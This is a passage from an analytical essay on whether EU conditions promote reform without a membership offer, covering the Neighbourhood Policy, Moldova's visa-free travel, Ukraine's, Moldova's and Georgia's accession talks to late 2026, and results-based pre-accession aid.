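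## Do conditions work when membership is not on offer?

Turkey's government could at least hold the EU to a promise of membership. When ten states joined in May 2004, the EU gained new neighbours to which it had made no such promise. It wanted them to reform too, but offered them smaller rewards.

### The European Neighbourhood Policy

In 2002 Romano Prodi, then president of the European Commission, wanted a framework in which the EU and its neighbours "could share everything but institutions" (European Commission, *Enlargement Weekly*, 2002). Neighbours would have access to the EU's market and programmes, but no seats or votes in its institutions. Prodi thought the EU would lose its cohesion if it kept admitting every country that applied.

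The European Commission's *Wider Europe — Neighbourhood* (2003) turned this into a proposal for Russia, Ukraine, Belarus, Moldova and ten Mediterranean partners, from Morocco to Syria. It offered no prospect of membership in the medium term, although it called enlargement the EU's most successful foreign policy instrument. The European Neighbourhood Policy began in May 2004. The EU added Armenia, Azerbaijan and Georgia a month later, and Russia declined to take part.

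The Mediterranean partners could never join, because the EU admits only European states. The position of the eastern neighbours was less clear. In *Enlargement will help to create long lasting stability*, the enlargement commissioner, Günter Verheugen, wrote that the policy "neither prepares for enlargement, nor rules it out". A Ukrainian minister could therefore see a trade agreement as a step towards membership, which makes it harder to use most of the evidence from the eastern countries to judge whether conditions work without an offer of membership.

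Each government agreed an action plan with the EU that set priorities for political reform, trade, justice, energy and other areas. The Commission adopted the first seven plans in December 2004, for Ukraine, Moldova, Israel, the Palestinian Authority, Morocco, Tunisia and Jordan (Agence Europe's *Commission adopts first action plans offering neighbouring countries option to take part* (2004)). In return, the EU offered more aid, participation in its programmes and a stake in its single market. The 2003 proposal also mentioned easier travel and, possibly later, visa-free entry.

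These terms were much looser than those for candidates. Lavenex and Schimmelfennig (2011), in *EU democracy promotion in the neighbourhood*, point out that each neighbour decided how far to cooperate on democracy, and one that did not could still work closely with the EU on trade, migration or the environment. In the earlier inequality for the accession bargain, p and q were close, so a government could expect much the same treatment whether or not it became more democratic.

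The EU tried to correct this in 2011, after uprisings in several Arab countries. Under a rule known as "more for more", it promised additional money, market access and mobility to neighbours that built "deep and sustainable" democracy. The definition, quoted in *Promoting democracy through economic conditionality in the ENP* (Theuns, 2016), included free elections, a free press, independent courts, action against corruption and democratic control of the armed forces. This was clearer than "shared values", but it did not specify how much money a given amount of reform would earn. *The Conditional Impact of Democracy Conditions* (Brusis, 2017) points out that the EU also wanted energy, border control and stability from the same governments. The EU therefore had reasons to reward some of them whatever they did about elections.

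### The effect on democracy

The EU had made its agreements with these countries conditional on democracy since the 1990s, so researchers could study the approach before the new policy took effect. Schimmelfennig (2005), in *European Neighborhood Policy*, compared Freedom House ratings for 16 neighbours when the EU began negotiating an agreement with each, when the two sides signed it, when it entered into force, and in 2004.

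The average rating worsened from 4.75 to about 5, on a scale where 7 is least free. Five countries improved, five stayed the same and six got worse. The EU had signed agreements with governments rated from 2 to 7, so it had hardly applied its own condition.

This simple comparison cannot show what would have happened without the agreements. But the later study of 36 countries, which had better controls, also found no consistent effect from offers short of membership.

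Schimmelfennig recognised that his figures could not explain the failure. Governments may have ignored the conditions because the EU did not enforce them, or the rewards may have been too small to matter even if it had. He therefore looked at Belarus, where the EU did enforce its conditions. In 1996 President Alyaksandr Lukashenka used a manipulated referendum to take control of parliament and the constitutional court. The EU stopped ratifying its partnership agreement with Belarus, suspended most aid and ended high-level contacts. European organisations later named four steps that would end the country's isolation:

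- seats for the opposition on the electoral commission;
- fair access for the opposition to state media;
- an election law that met international standards;
- real powers for parliament.

Lukashenka made only tactical concessions. The EU's demands were fairly specific, but the main material reward was a partnership agreement of the kind it had concluded with the other former Soviet republics. He also preferred integration with Russia, and he might have lost office if he had met the demands.

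Schimmelfennig cites Belarus to support his view that weak incentives and high costs explain the failure more than inconsistency does. The case is good evidence that consistency is not enough. It is weaker evidence about the effect of small rewards, because a credible offer of membership would probably have failed too, as it did with Mečiar in Slovakia.

Buscaneanu and Li (2023), in *The External Incentives Model Embedded*, tested the external incentives model on Armenia, Azerbaijan, Georgia, Moldova and Ukraine. They compared the countries and analysed data on them over time, accounting for domestic conditions and international influences other than the EU. They separated the costs of domestic transformation from regulatory costs. Democracy was weaker where transformation costs were higher, and it tended to consolidate where the benefits of transformation exceeded the costs.

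The external incentives model therefore seems to apply outside the candidate countries too. But five countries are a small sample, and what a ruler would lose by complying is hard to separate from the outcome. A ruler who stays in power by rigging elections would lose a great deal from democracy, partly because his country is already undemocratic.

Brusis thinks democratic conditions work only where a country has close ties with the EU and its government faces serious competition at home. On the World Bank's measure of political participation and free expression, Georgia, Moldova and Ukraine improved after 2004, while Armenia, Azerbaijan and Belarus stagnated or declined. Trade alone does not explain the difference. Azerbaijan did 73 per cent of its trade with the EU, the largest share of the six, but most of this was oil and gas. Moldova had far closer personal ties, with migrants in the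 EU amounting to 7.9 per cent of its population, against 0.4 per cent for Azerbaijan.

Georgia, Moldova and Ukraine were also the three countries that wanted to join the EU, so their progress is not clear evidence that conditions work without the hope of membership. Ukraine's protests of 2013 and 2014 are hard to interpret for the same reason. Several hundred thousand people demonstrated after President Viktor Yanukovych's government refused to sign an association agreement with the EU, even though the agreement did not promise membership. The protests eventually drove him from power. But Brusis reports that many protesters associated the EU with cleaner government and prosperity, and that many Ukrainians already thought of their country as a future member.

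### Technical rules and contact between officials

Lavenex and Schimmelfennig see more potential in cooperation between ministries and agencies. EU laws on subjects such as the environment often contain rules that make government more open. These rules may require officials to publish information, consult the people affected and let them appeal. A neighbour that adopts such a law also adopts these rules, even if nobody presents them as democratic reform.

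Lavenex and Schimmelfennig expect officials to learn the rules by working regularly with their EU counterparts on shared problems. This should work best where the requirements in EU law are precise, contacts are well organised and other international bodies ask for the same thing. Turkey's continued asylum reforms are some evidence for this.

In such cases it is hard to tell whether officials were persuaded or simply wanted a better asylum system. The effects are also modest. Lavenex and Schimmelfennig acknowledge that administrative openness can spread within a country that remains partly authoritarian. An environment ministry may consult residents about a factory while the government still controls the courts and television. Governments may accept these rules because they do not threaten anyone's hold on power.

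Theuns argues, as a separate objection, that rewarding countries with access to the EU's market works against the democracy the reward is meant to encourage. A country that wants access has to adopt many of the EU's economic rules, which leaves its elected politicians with fewer choices. The EU could avoid the problem by offering membership, or by giving aid that depends only on democratic reform.

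### Visa-free travel for Moldova

The best evidence that smaller rewards can work comes from visa liberalisation, in which the EU lets a country's citizens make short visits without a visa once their government has met a list of conditions. This saves them the cost, paperwork and uncertainty of applying for a visa, though it does not give them a right to work in the EU. In Moldova, where many families had relatives working in the EU, the benefit was valuable and easy to understand.

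Talks began in June 2010, and the Commission presented an action plan the following January. The plan's four parts covered secure passports and other documents; irregular migration; public order; and external relations and fundamental rights. Moldova first had to pass the necessary laws and then show it was applying them, according to the European Commission's *Implementation by the Republic of Moldova of the Action Plan* (2012).

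Much of this was technical and threatened few politicians. But Moldova also had to strengthen its anti-corruption agency and pass a controversial law against discrimination. It passed laws on both in 2012, and that November the Council agreed that Moldova had completed the first phase.

In the second phase, the Commission checked for itself how Moldova was applying the laws instead of relying on the country's own reports. It sent EU officials and experts from member states on missions that lasted four weeks and ended in March 2013. They paid particular attention to discrimination and human trafficking, and the government promised to act on their recommendations (European Commission). In November 2013 the Commission found that Moldova had met every benchmark. No other country in the EU's Eastern Partnership had done so by then, according to *Moldova is prepared for visa-free travel regime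 with EU*. Visa-free travel began in April 2014, just over three years after the government received the action plan.

The timing suggests that the reward of visa-free travel probably mattered, especially for the anti-discrimination law, which the government had little other reason to pass then. But Moldova's leaders also hoped to join the EU, which may have made them more willing to comply. That hope was not enough to produce quick results, since Ukraine and Georgia shared it and did not obtain visa-free travel until 2017.

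#### What lasted and what did not

The EU can bring back the visa requirement if, for example, irregular migration rises sharply or a country stops taking back its own citizens. Since 2017 the Commission has also published regular reports on whether visa-free countries still meet their benchmarks. These cover visa policy, asylum applications, returns and security cooperation (Moldpres' *Moldovan citizens to further benefit from visa-free regime with Schengen countries*). Moldova has kept its visa-free status throughout, and the eighth report, from December 2025, found that the country had taken the measures needed to keep it (Radio Moldova's *The European Commission confirms that Moldovan citizens continue to meet the conditions*).

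Moldova's record on corruption was much worse. Visa-free travel began in 2014, and by the end of that year fraudulent loans had drained about $1 billion from three Moldovan banks. In 2020 the Commission reported that Moldova and Ukraine had made little progress in prosecuting those responsible for bank fraud or recovering the money, according to *The European Commission Has Assessed*, in the Moldovan newspaper Ziarul de Gardă. The Commission also criticised the small number of convictions for high-level corruption (IPN's *Moldova continues to fulfill visa liberalization requirements, European Commission report*), but it still concluded that both countries met the requirements for visa-free travel.

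The threat to suspend visa-free travel was probably more credible for migration than for corruption. A rise in unfounded asylum claims creates a problem that EU governments can measure and that affects them directly. A failure to prosecute bankers mostly harms Moldovans, and suspension would harm them again by punishing ordinary travellers for the failures of politicians and prosecutors.

Once Moldova became a candidate in 2022, the EU had another way to apply pressure. From 2023 the Commission also used its annual enlargement reports to monitor the visa conditions (Moldpres, *European Commission finds out that Moldova fulfills commitments*, 2022).

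### Is membership the only reward that works?

The neighbourhood policy is weak evidence that small rewards fail, because most of its rewards were also vague, distant and only loosely tied to reform. Moldova's visa-free travel was a small reward too, but it was within reach and the government knew exactly what it had to do to earn it. Lavenex and Schimmelfennig also argue that aid and association agreements can be more credible than membership, which takes years of negotiation and often divides the member states.

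Under the earlier inequality, a small reward can outweigh a large one. Suppose membership is worth 100 to a government but is 15 years away, and complying raises the chance of entry by 0.3. With the same yearly discount factor of 0.9, complying is worth about 6 today. If visa-free travel is worth 20 but is three years away, and complying raises the chance of getting it by 0.8, complying is worth about 12 today.

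A government that stood to lose 30 would reject both offers, but it would accept credible membership in five years, which is worth about 41 in the example. This fits Turkey's refusal to narrow its anti-terrorism law even for visa-free travel within months. A reward with clear terms and a short wait can still be too small to persuade a government to make some reforms.

Rewards other than membership therefore appear to work too, though membership may be the only one large enough to persuade a government to make reforms that threaten its power. Even that is uncertain, because the EU has seldom offered its neighbours anything as definite as visa-free travel in return for free elections or independent courts.

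## What changed when war made enlargement urgent?

Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022. Ukraine applied to join the EU four days later, and Moldova and Georgia followed on 3 March. Until then the EU had treated all three as neighbours, with association agreements that did not promise membership. On 23 June, EU leaders made Ukraine and Moldova candidates, a decision Montenegro had waited two years for.

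The Commission followed its usual procedure, but much faster. It sent Ukraine the questionnaire in April, received the last answers in May and recommended candidate status on 17 June. *The interest of values*, a paper from the think tank European Council on Foreign Relations, concludes that security drove the decision more than progress on democratic reform did. It adds that the pace of the later steps caused some surprise in the Western Balkans.

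| | Ukraine | Moldova | Georgia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied | 28 February 2022 | 3 March 2022 | 3 March 2022 |
| Became a candidate | 23 June 2022 | 23 June 2022 | 14 December 2023 |
| Talks formally began | 25 June 2024 | 25 June 2024 | – |
| First cluster opened | 15 June 2026 | 15 June 2026 | – |
| Clusters open on 2 December 2026 | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 | – |
| Government's target for ending talks | End of 2028 | Early 2028 | – |

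### Status first, reforms afterwards

The Commission recommended candidate status for Ukraine on the understanding that the country would then take seven steps:

- select Constitutional Court judges for their integrity and professional skill;
- finish vetting and appointing the members of the two bodies that govern the judiciary;
- investigate and convict more corrupt senior officials, and appoint new heads of the two main anti-corruption agencies;
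- bring its money-laundering law up to international standards and plan a reform of the police and other law enforcement bodies;
- apply its law against the political influence of oligarchs;
- pass a media law in line with EU rules;
- finish reforming its laws on national minorities.

Montenegro had also become a candidate first and then had to meet a list of priorities before talks could begin. Albania received its list in 2010 but did not become a candidate until 2014.

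The EU was unlikely to take away Ukraine's new candidate status, but it could refuse to open accession talks, so the seven steps became conditions for opening them. In June 2023 the Commission considered two steps complete, those on the judicial bodies and the media law. By November it had added the steps on the Constitutional Court and money laundering. It then recommended opening talks, although the steps on corruption, oligarchs and minorities were unfinished. To complete those, it asked for a few laws, such as one to let the main anti-corruption agency hire more staff. Ukraine's parliament passed most of them on 8 December, six days before EU leaders agreed to open talks. In June 2024 the Commission declared the remaining conditions met.

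Granting the status early evidently did not end the pressure to reform, because another reward was close and the government knew which laws it had to pass to earn it. But the EU had again acted before the government completed the list, and the unmet requirements included more convictions.

### Two years without a cluster

Talks formally began on 25 June 2024, but the EU opened no cluster for almost two years because Hungary's prime minister, Viktor Orbán, would not agree. At the summit of December 2023 he had left the room so that the other 26 leaders could decide to open talks without him. He did not step aside again. (Babel (2026), a Ukrainian news site, puts the length of the veto at 17 months, presumably counting from early 2025, when the first cluster could have opened.)

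Orbán's stated reason was Ukraine's treatment of the roughly 80,000 ethnic Hungarians in its westernmost region, Zakarpattia. The Commission had made minority rights one of its seven steps and was satisfied with the result, but Hungary was not. Orbán also opposed Ukraine's membership as such and organised a national consultation against it in 2025, so probably no law on schools would have changed his mind. Much like Macedonia during its dispute with Greece, Ukraine could do what the Commission asked and still get nothing.

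Moldova had no such dispute with Hungary. It still had to wait because the EU had politically linked its bid to Ukraine's, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's parliament passes minority schools bill to appease Hungary, advance EU talks*.

### A new government in Budapest

Péter Magyar's party defeated Orbán's in April 2026, and Magyar became prime minister in May. On 3 June he announced an agreement with Ukraine on its Hungarian minority, according to the Kyiv Independent's *EU opens 1st negotiation cluster for Ukraine, Moldova* (2026). The agreement covers education, public administration, culture and the use of national symbols. The EU opened the fundamentals cluster with Ukraine and Moldova on 15 June and the external relations cluster on 14 July, when four candidates held accession conferences (Pala, 2026).

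The minority dispute had held up the talks for two years, and a new Hungarian government settled it within weeks. This suggests the dispute had not been the main obstacle, though Ukraine may also have been more willing to make concessions to a government that did not reject its membership outright.

Magyar dropped Orbán's blanket refusal but kept the veto. His government blocked the opening of further clusters until Ukraine began to carry out the agreement, starting with schools. The Ukrainian parliament received a bill on 1 October and passed it in both readings on 12 October, according to The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet. President Volodymyr Zelensky signed it the same day. On 13 October the EU opened the clusters on the internal market and competitiveness, bringing the number of open chapters to 24 of 33.

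The law lets children from some minorities use their own language more at school, alongside Ukrainian. A school can apply for special status if more than half its pupils study in a minority language, and keeps it as long as the share stays above 20 per cent. The new rights apply to official EU languages and the languages of indigenous peoples, but not to Russian. Ukraine's education ministry estimated that 149 schools would qualify, about 1.2 per cent of the total (Interfax-Ukraine's *Rada passes law on national minority educational rights*).

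This exchange had nearly everything recommended under the external incentives model. Ukraine knew which law Hungary wanted, the reward was a day away, and few people in Ukraine stood to lose much. Hungary's foreign minister, Anita Orbán, had said publicly that the vote would unblock the two clusters. But one member state both set the condition and decided whether Ukraine had met it.

Hungary then became less predictable. At four meetings between 20 October and 10 November, it declined to approve the screening results for the last two clusters, which cover areas such as transport, energy, the environment and farming. NV, a Ukrainian news site, reported that Ukraine's ambassador to the EU, Taras Kachka, disputed the word "blocking" and said Hungary had asked for more time. EU diplomats thought the new government did not want to seem too accommodating after years of hostile rhetoric about Ukraine,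 according to a Kyiv Independent report relayed by the Bulgarian site Actualno. A government that has just passed the law it was asked for learns very little from such a delay, except that the law was not enough.

On 20 November, Hungary lifted its veto on the first decision on opening clusters 4 and 5. According to Европейская правда's *Венгрия сняла вето с первого решения об открытии кластеров 4 и 5* (2026), the EU would then invite Ukraine and Moldova to submit their negotiating positions and draft its own, which all 27 members would have to approve before a conference could open the clusters. Ministers were next due to meet on 15 December. The two clusters were still closed on 2 December, but further openings could come that month, according to The New Union Post's *The month of truth for historic 2026 of EU accession is here* (2026).

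Magyar agreed to open clusters, but when he met Zelensky in Zakarpattia on 24 November, he said that membership "must be earned" and that accelerated accession did not exist (UNN's *EU accession must be earned* (2026)). He also pointed to the Western Balkan countries, which have waited much longer.

### Open clusters, unfinished reforms

While Hungary was holding up the last two clusters, the Commission published its annual assessment. The Commission considered both countries ready to open all the clusters, but found that Ukraine had made only "limited progress" on its plan for the rule of law, according to the Kyiv Independent's *EU says Ukraine must speed up rule of law reforms* (2026). Most of the ten reforms that Kos and the Ukrainian government had agreed in December 2025 were still outstanding. Ukraine had resisted giving independent international experts a role in nominating judges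 and had not changed how it appoints its prosecutor general, whom the president chooses and parliament confirms. The previous prosecutor general had lost the post during a corruption investigation and fled to Austria.

The Commission estimated that Ukraine could close seven chapters by the end of 2027. Ukraine would then have to close the other 26 in one year to finish on its own timetable. Montenegro, which is not at war, went from 12 closed chapters in mid-December 2025 to 21 in early November 2026.

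The final wording may have been kinder than the Commission's first judgement. Radio Svoboda, the Ukrainian service of Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, reported that the Commission had removed a reference to slower reforms from its main policy document. The published text said instead that reforms had gradually continued and had recently sped up. Ukraine got a new prime minister in July, and EU diplomats noticed more activity after that, so the kinder wording may also have been accurate.

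Hungary's veto delayed Moldova and Ukraine equally, so it cannot explain why Moldova reformed faster. In November the Commission sent the member states its report on Moldova's interim benchmarks for the rule of law. If they approve it, Moldova can begin closing chapters. Ukraine hopes to reach that point in the first half of 2027. The war explains part of the gap. Political resistance probably also contributes, because several of the reforms Ukraine has yet to make would reduce its president's and parliament's influence over prosecutors.

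### Ukraine's anti-corruption agencies in July 2025

Ukraine created two bodies to tackle high-level corruption after the 2014 revolution, under pressure from its own activists, the EU and the International Monetary Fund. The National Anti-Corruption Bureau (NABU) investigates, and the Specialised Anti-Corruption Prosecutor's Office (SAPO) supervises its cases and takes them to court. By summer 2025 they were investigating people close to the president.

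On 22 July 2025 parliament passed a law that put both bodies under the control of the prosecutor general, and Zelensky signed it that night. Thousands of people demonstrated in Kyiv and other cities in the first large protests against the government since the invasion. Kos called the law a serious step back the same day. On 23 July Commission president Ursula von der Leyen asked Zelensky for an explanation, and by evening he had promised a new bill. Parliament restored the agencies' independence on 31 July, with no votes against.

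The protests and the EU's criticism began within hours of each other, so the timing does not show which of them moved Zelensky. It is more helpful to compare what each could threaten. The EU could not threaten to keep the clusters closed, because Orbán was already doing that, but it could threaten to withhold money Ukraine depended on. On 25 July the Commission said it would pay about €3 billion of a planned €4.5 billion, though the official reason was that Ukraine had missed other reforms. Ukraine could not hold elections under martial law, so protest was the only way voters could punish the government, and a government at war badly needs the public's trust.

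The ten reforms of December 2025 offer a rough comparison. They concern the same subject, and the EU has pressed for them through reports, meetings and a joint task force, yet after eleven months most had not happened. EU pressure was enough to get the schools law, which threatened nobody powerful, but it has had much less effect on the appointment of prosecutors. The protests therefore probably explain why Zelensky gave way in days, and the EU's objections made it harder for him to wait until people went home.

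The comparison is not exact, because it is easier to organise a protest for the repeal of one law than one about ten reforms that parliament has not yet passed. Many of the protesters also feared that the law would end Ukraine's chances of joining the EU, so the prospect of membership may have influenced the government through them.

The reversal also only restored the earlier position. The agencies have since won final convictions in high-level cases, and the Commission credits them with Ukraine's improved rating on corruption. But the Commission still wants them to be able to investigate members of parliament without the prosecutor general's consent, according to TVN24's *Komisja Europejska stawia warunki Ukrainie*.

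### Georgia

In June 2022 the EU gave Georgia 12 priorities to meet before it could become a candidate. In November 2023 the Commission found that Georgia had met three of them and recommended candidate status anyway, on the understanding that Georgia would take nine further steps. EU leaders agreed that December.

Georgia's ruling party, Georgian Dream, had tried in March 2023 to pass a law requiring many foreign-funded organisations to register as agents of foreign influence. It withdrew the bill after two nights of protest and strong criticism from the EU. In April 2024, less than four months after Georgia became a candidate, the party brought back a nearly identical bill. The protests were larger and the EU's warnings more explicit, but parliament passed the bill in May.

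Georgian Dream may have given way in 2023 because Georgia did not yet have candidate status. Turkey's government had likewise been more willing to change its penal code before its accession talks opened than afterwards. But Georgian Dream also had more to lose by retreating a second time, because it faced an election in October 2024 and the law's targets included election monitors and critics of the government.

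EU leaders declared in June 2024 that the law had brought Georgia's accession process to a de facto halt. That November, after a disputed election, Georgia's prime minister said his government would not seek to open talks before the end of 2028. In November 2026 the Commission again called Georgia "a candidate country in name only", according to The Brussels Times. The Commission will issue no new recommendations to the government (JAMnews' *European Commission* (2026)). Georgia has still not completed the nine steps. The EU has suspended visa-free travel for holders of diplomatic and service passports and warned that ordinary travellers could lose it too, according to The Messenger's *EU Says Georgia's Accession Process Remains 'De Facto Halted' Amid Democratic Backsliding* (2026).

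The EU thus carried out its threat against Georgia, even though Russia has troops there and a strong interest in keeping the EU out. This made little difference, because Georgian Dream, like Mečiar in Slovakia, would have risked losing power by complying.

### Does urgency weaken the threat or restore the promise?

The war has made Ukraine more valuable to the EU, so the threat to exclude it is less credible. The Commission now praises Ukraine's defence industry, raw materials and farmland, and says the country already contributes to Europe's defence. A Ukrainian minister could reasonably conclude that the EU will not keep Ukraine out to get a better procedure for appointing prosecutors. The EU's habit of granting each step slightly before a candidate has met all the conditions supports the same conclusion.

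Before 2022, however, there was hardly any promise to weaken. EU members had not agreed that Ukraine, Moldova or Georgia would ever join, and ECFR describes the previous 20 years as "enlargement stasis". The war also made members keener to finish talks with earlier candidates. Albania opened all its negotiating clusters in just over a year, and the Commission thinks it could finish its talks by the end of 2027.

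ECFR argues that the EU doesn't have to choose between strict conditions and security, because strict conditions are part of its security policy. Weak courts and captured media make a country easier for Russia to influence, it says, and recent trouble with the rule of law in Hungary and Poland shows what an undemocratic member can do to the EU from inside. This is a good account of the EU's long-term interest but less convincing as a prediction of what it will do, because governments would face the consequences of refusing Ukraine immediately and those of admitting it too early only later.

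Both effects can occur together, and the earlier inequality shows why the net result can still favour reform. As before, suppose membership is worth 100 and the yearly discount factor is 0.9. Suppose also that before the war a neighbour was 20 years from entry, with a 0.1 chance of getting in if it complied and no chance if it did not. Complying was then worth about 1. If the war brings entry within eight years and raises the chance to 0.6 with compliance and 0.3 without, complying is worth about 13, even though the threat of exclusion is much weaker. If the chance without compliance rises to 0.5, the value of complying falls to about 4. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that urgency helps reform until governments start to think they will get in regardless.

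Ukraine's government has little evidence yet of how much unfinished reform EU members will overlook in a country at war. Opening a cluster of negotiating chapters commits the EU to very little, which may be why members have been generous about it. Closing chapters is a more serious step, and Ukraine has yet to meet the interim benchmarks for it. Members will have to decide how strict to be when the Commission reports on those benchmarks.

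## What can be given before full membership?

Ukraine and Moldova have opened most of their clusters, but opening a cluster gives a candidate no money or access to the EU's market. The EU can offer both before accession. It has paid aid to future members since 1989, and it lets candidates use parts of the single market.

### Aid from PHARE to IPA III

PHARE, the earliest aid programme, began in 1989 to help Poland and Hungary as they left communism. The EU soon extended it to other countries in the region, and in the late 1990s turned it into a programme for preparing future members. In 2000 the EU added one fund for transport and the environment and another for farming. The Instrument for Pre-accession Assistance (IPA) replaced all three in 2007.

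| Programme | Years | Planned amount |
|---|---|---|
| PHARE and the two later funds | 2000–2006 | About €3.1 billion a year (1999 prices) |
| IPA I | 2007–2013 | €11.5 billion |
| IPA II | 2014–2020 | About €12 billion |
| IPA III | 2021–2027 | €14.2 billion |
| Reform and Growth Facility for the Western Balkans | 2024–2027 | €2 billion in grants, €4 billion in loans |
| Ukraine Facility | 2024–2027 | Up to €17 billion in grants, €33 billion in loans |

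Most of the older EU aid pays for projects that the Commission and the candidate's government agree on, such as a training course for judges or a new railway line. A candidate can therefore finish every project and still have courts that take orders from ministers.

The European Court of Auditors' *EU support for the rule of law in the Western Balkans*, published in January 2022, found that EU aid to the six countries of the region that hope to join had helped with technical matters, such as drafting laws and making courts more efficient, but had little overall impact on fundamental reforms. The aid came to about €700 million between 2014 and 2020, according to Agence Europe's *EU support for Rule of law has little impact on fundamental reforms*. NKU's *ECA*, a summary from Slovakia's national audit office, says that weak judicial independence, concentrated power, political interference and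 corruption persisted. The auditors thought governments lacked the political will to deal with these problems.

The external incentives model would have predicted this. The aid averaged about €100 million a year across six countries, and little of it depended on results. Aid on those terms could hardly outweigh a minister's interest in controlling the prosecutors who might charge him. The auditors recommended stronger conditions, along with more support for independent media and civil society groups.

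### Payment for completed reforms

The two facilities of 2024 work differently. Each government agrees a list of reforms with the Commission, each with a deadline, and the EU pays once the Commission has checked that a reform is complete. In the Western Balkans, each step has its own payment, as European Western Balkans' *The winners and losers of the EU's Growth Plan* (2026) explains. The facility there is the financial part of a wider Growth Plan, which also offers access to parts of the single market.

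Deadlines fall at the end of June and December, and governments submit their reports and payment requests within about two weeks. A government that misses a deadline has another 12 months to finish, or 24 months for reforms that were due in 2024. After that the country loses the money permanently, according to Albeu's *EU disburses fifth tranche to Albania, Montenegro and North Macedonia*, an Albanian report based on Radio Free Europe's coverage. Večernji list's *BIH i Srbija gube milijune EU sredstava, a razlog je vrlo jednostavan* (2026) quotes an EU official who compared the arrangement to an hourly job that pays only for work done.

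The Ukraine Facility uses the same principle, but for much larger sums and with quarterly payments. In summer 2025 the Commission cut Ukraine's payment by about a third because the government had completed only 13 of the 16 steps due. The three unfinished steps were reforms of local government, of the agency that manages seized assets and of the selection of judges for the anti-corruption court. Ukraine needs foreign money to keep its state running, so refusing to pay anything would do it great harm, and the EU is unlikely to do that. Because each step has its own sum attached, the EU can hold back a third of a payment without bankrupting a country it is helping to defend.

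### The payments of December 2026

On 4 December 2026 the Commission paid almost €338 million to three of the six Western Balkan countries. The table shows the amounts, from Albeu, and the percentage of the required reform each country had completed, from Kosmo's *338 Millionen für drei Balkan-Staaten* (2026).

| Country | Paid in December 2026 | Total so far | Required reforms completed |
|---|---|---|---|
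| Albania | €185.7 million | €398.5 million | 80% |
| Montenegro | €80.8 million | €170.1 million | 94% |
| North Macedonia | €70.7 million | €212.8 million | 56% |
| Kosovo | Nothing | €61.8 million, as an advance | – |
| Serbia | Nothing | No payment since January | – |
| Bosnia and Herzegovina | Nothing | Nothing | – |

The reforms varied greatly in difficulty. Calea Europeană's *UE alocă aproximativ 338 de milioane de euro* describes action against organised crime and corruption in Albania, and computers for schools and help for women seeking work in Montenegro. North Macedonia made it easier for small firms to borrow, improved the supervision of state companies and passed laws on the rule of law. Giving schools computers rarely threatens a minister's power, so a government may have a high completion rate without having made the reforms it most wanted to avoid.

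Serbia's payments stopped over changes to its judicial laws. Earlier in 2026 it was waiting for two instalments, of €163.1 million and €265 million, according to Kosmo's *EU zahlt Westbalkan-Förderung aus*. The Commission wanted Serbia to follow the advice of the Venice Commission, a body of legal experts at the Council of Europe. Serbia later withdrew the laws, and the Commission is now reviewing its request. The money may well have contributed to the withdrawal, but Serbia's government had also faced large student protests. The withdrawal, like Ukraine's retreat over its anti-corruption agencies, restored an earlier position without adding any new reform.

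Bosnia and Kosovo have permanently lost EU money. Bosnia lost €108 million by missing a 2025 deadline for adopting its list of reforms. Kosovo lost about €40 million after failing to complete reforms due by June 2026, according to Digi24's *Balcanii de Vest cu două viteze*, a Romanian report based on the news site Euractiv. Kosovo had been in a political crisis for 18 months, and Bosnia's institutions were paralysed. A payment for passing a law has little effect when no government can get the law through parliament. Marko Todorović, an analyst at CEP, contrasts both countries with Serbia, which he says had a capable administration and a comfortable majority and could have reformed if it had wanted to.

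The Commission plans to give part of the forfeited money to the countries that did better. By mid-2027, Montenegro and Albania will each get 15 per cent more than their original allocation and North Macedonia 10 per cent more, according to The New Union Post's *EU's Growth Plan to reallocate tens of millions by mid-2027* (2026). This makes the threat of forfeiture more credible, because three governments now have an interest in the Commission carrying it out.

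#### Has the new design worked?

The six countries had completed 63 per cent of the reforms due by November 2026, up from 38 per cent a year earlier, according to The Brussels Times' *Western Balkans edge closer to EU as Brussels demands more reforms*. The first forfeiture deadline passed in June 2026, so the rise may show that governments respond when they are about to lose money. It may also reflect Albania and Montenegro's better prospects of joining the EU.

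The EU has paid out much less through the facility than it promised. By December 2026 it had disbursed €1.01 billion, according to Report's *EC allocates nearly €338M to 3 Western Balkan countries* (2026). That is about 17 per cent of the total, with roughly a year left. Low spending can mean that the Commission is enforcing its conditions, but a government that receives little money may also stop counting on it.

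Even a successful payment can take years to produce anything voters notice, so a prime minister who meets a hard condition on time may leave office before the benefits appear. In the December round, a little under half of each country's money went to its state budget and the rest to investment projects. Much of the facility's project money passes through the Western Balkans Investment Framework, which combines EU grants with loans from development banks. The European Court of Auditors' *Western Balkans Investment Framework* (2026) found that the EU had allocated €2.7 billion to transport projects since 2015 but had paid only €527 million by mid-2025. Projects started late, and the auditors criticised the supervision of the work. Euronews (2026) reports that they also found funds had been released beyond the level of work completed.

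Neither audit tests whether payment by results improves courts. Nevenka Vuksanović, who directs the Centre for Democracy and Human Rights in Montenegro, is sceptical. She told Euractiv that the country regularly met or exceeded its numerical targets, but that the documents needed to check what the numbers meant were often missing or unpublished. She found the widest gap between declared and verifiable progress in judicial independence and the rule of law. Paying for each step gives a government a reason to complete it as written, so the effect on the courts depends heavily on how well the Commission defined the step.

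### Staged accession as CEPS and CEP proposed it

The two facilities reward individual reforms. The staged accession model that the think tanks CEP and CEPS developed would reward a country's overall level of preparation with a growing role in EU institutions as well as money. The model converts the Commission's written assessments into scores from 1 to 5, and a country moves up a stage when its scores are high enough.

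| Stage | Approximate score needed | Funding | Role in EU institutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Initial accession | 3 ("moderate") | Part of what a member would get | Observer in some bodies, without a vote |
| 2. Intermediate accession | Between 3 and 4 | A larger part | Joins more of the discussions, without a vote |
| 3. New member state | 4 ("good") | Broadly the same as other members | Votes where a majority decides, but has no veto |
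| 4. Conventional membership | – | The same as other members | Full rights, including the veto |

Blockmans and Emerson, who co-wrote the model, scored nine countries for 2025. Montenegro averaged 3.4, North Macedonia 3.2 and Albania 3.1, while the other six averaged between 1.8 and 2.7. On those averages, only the top three, which are also the three countries that received money in December 2026, would have reached the first stage.

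The model's main advantage is an earlier reward. Serbia scored 2.7 and had gained 0.1 points in a year. Blockmans and Emerson calculate that at that pace it would need 13 years to reach a score of 4. It would need only three years to reach a score of 3. The first stage would also reward North Macedonia for the reforms it has made. Its accession talks are stuck because EU leaders want it to mention its Bulgarian community in the constitution, which its present government refuses to do.

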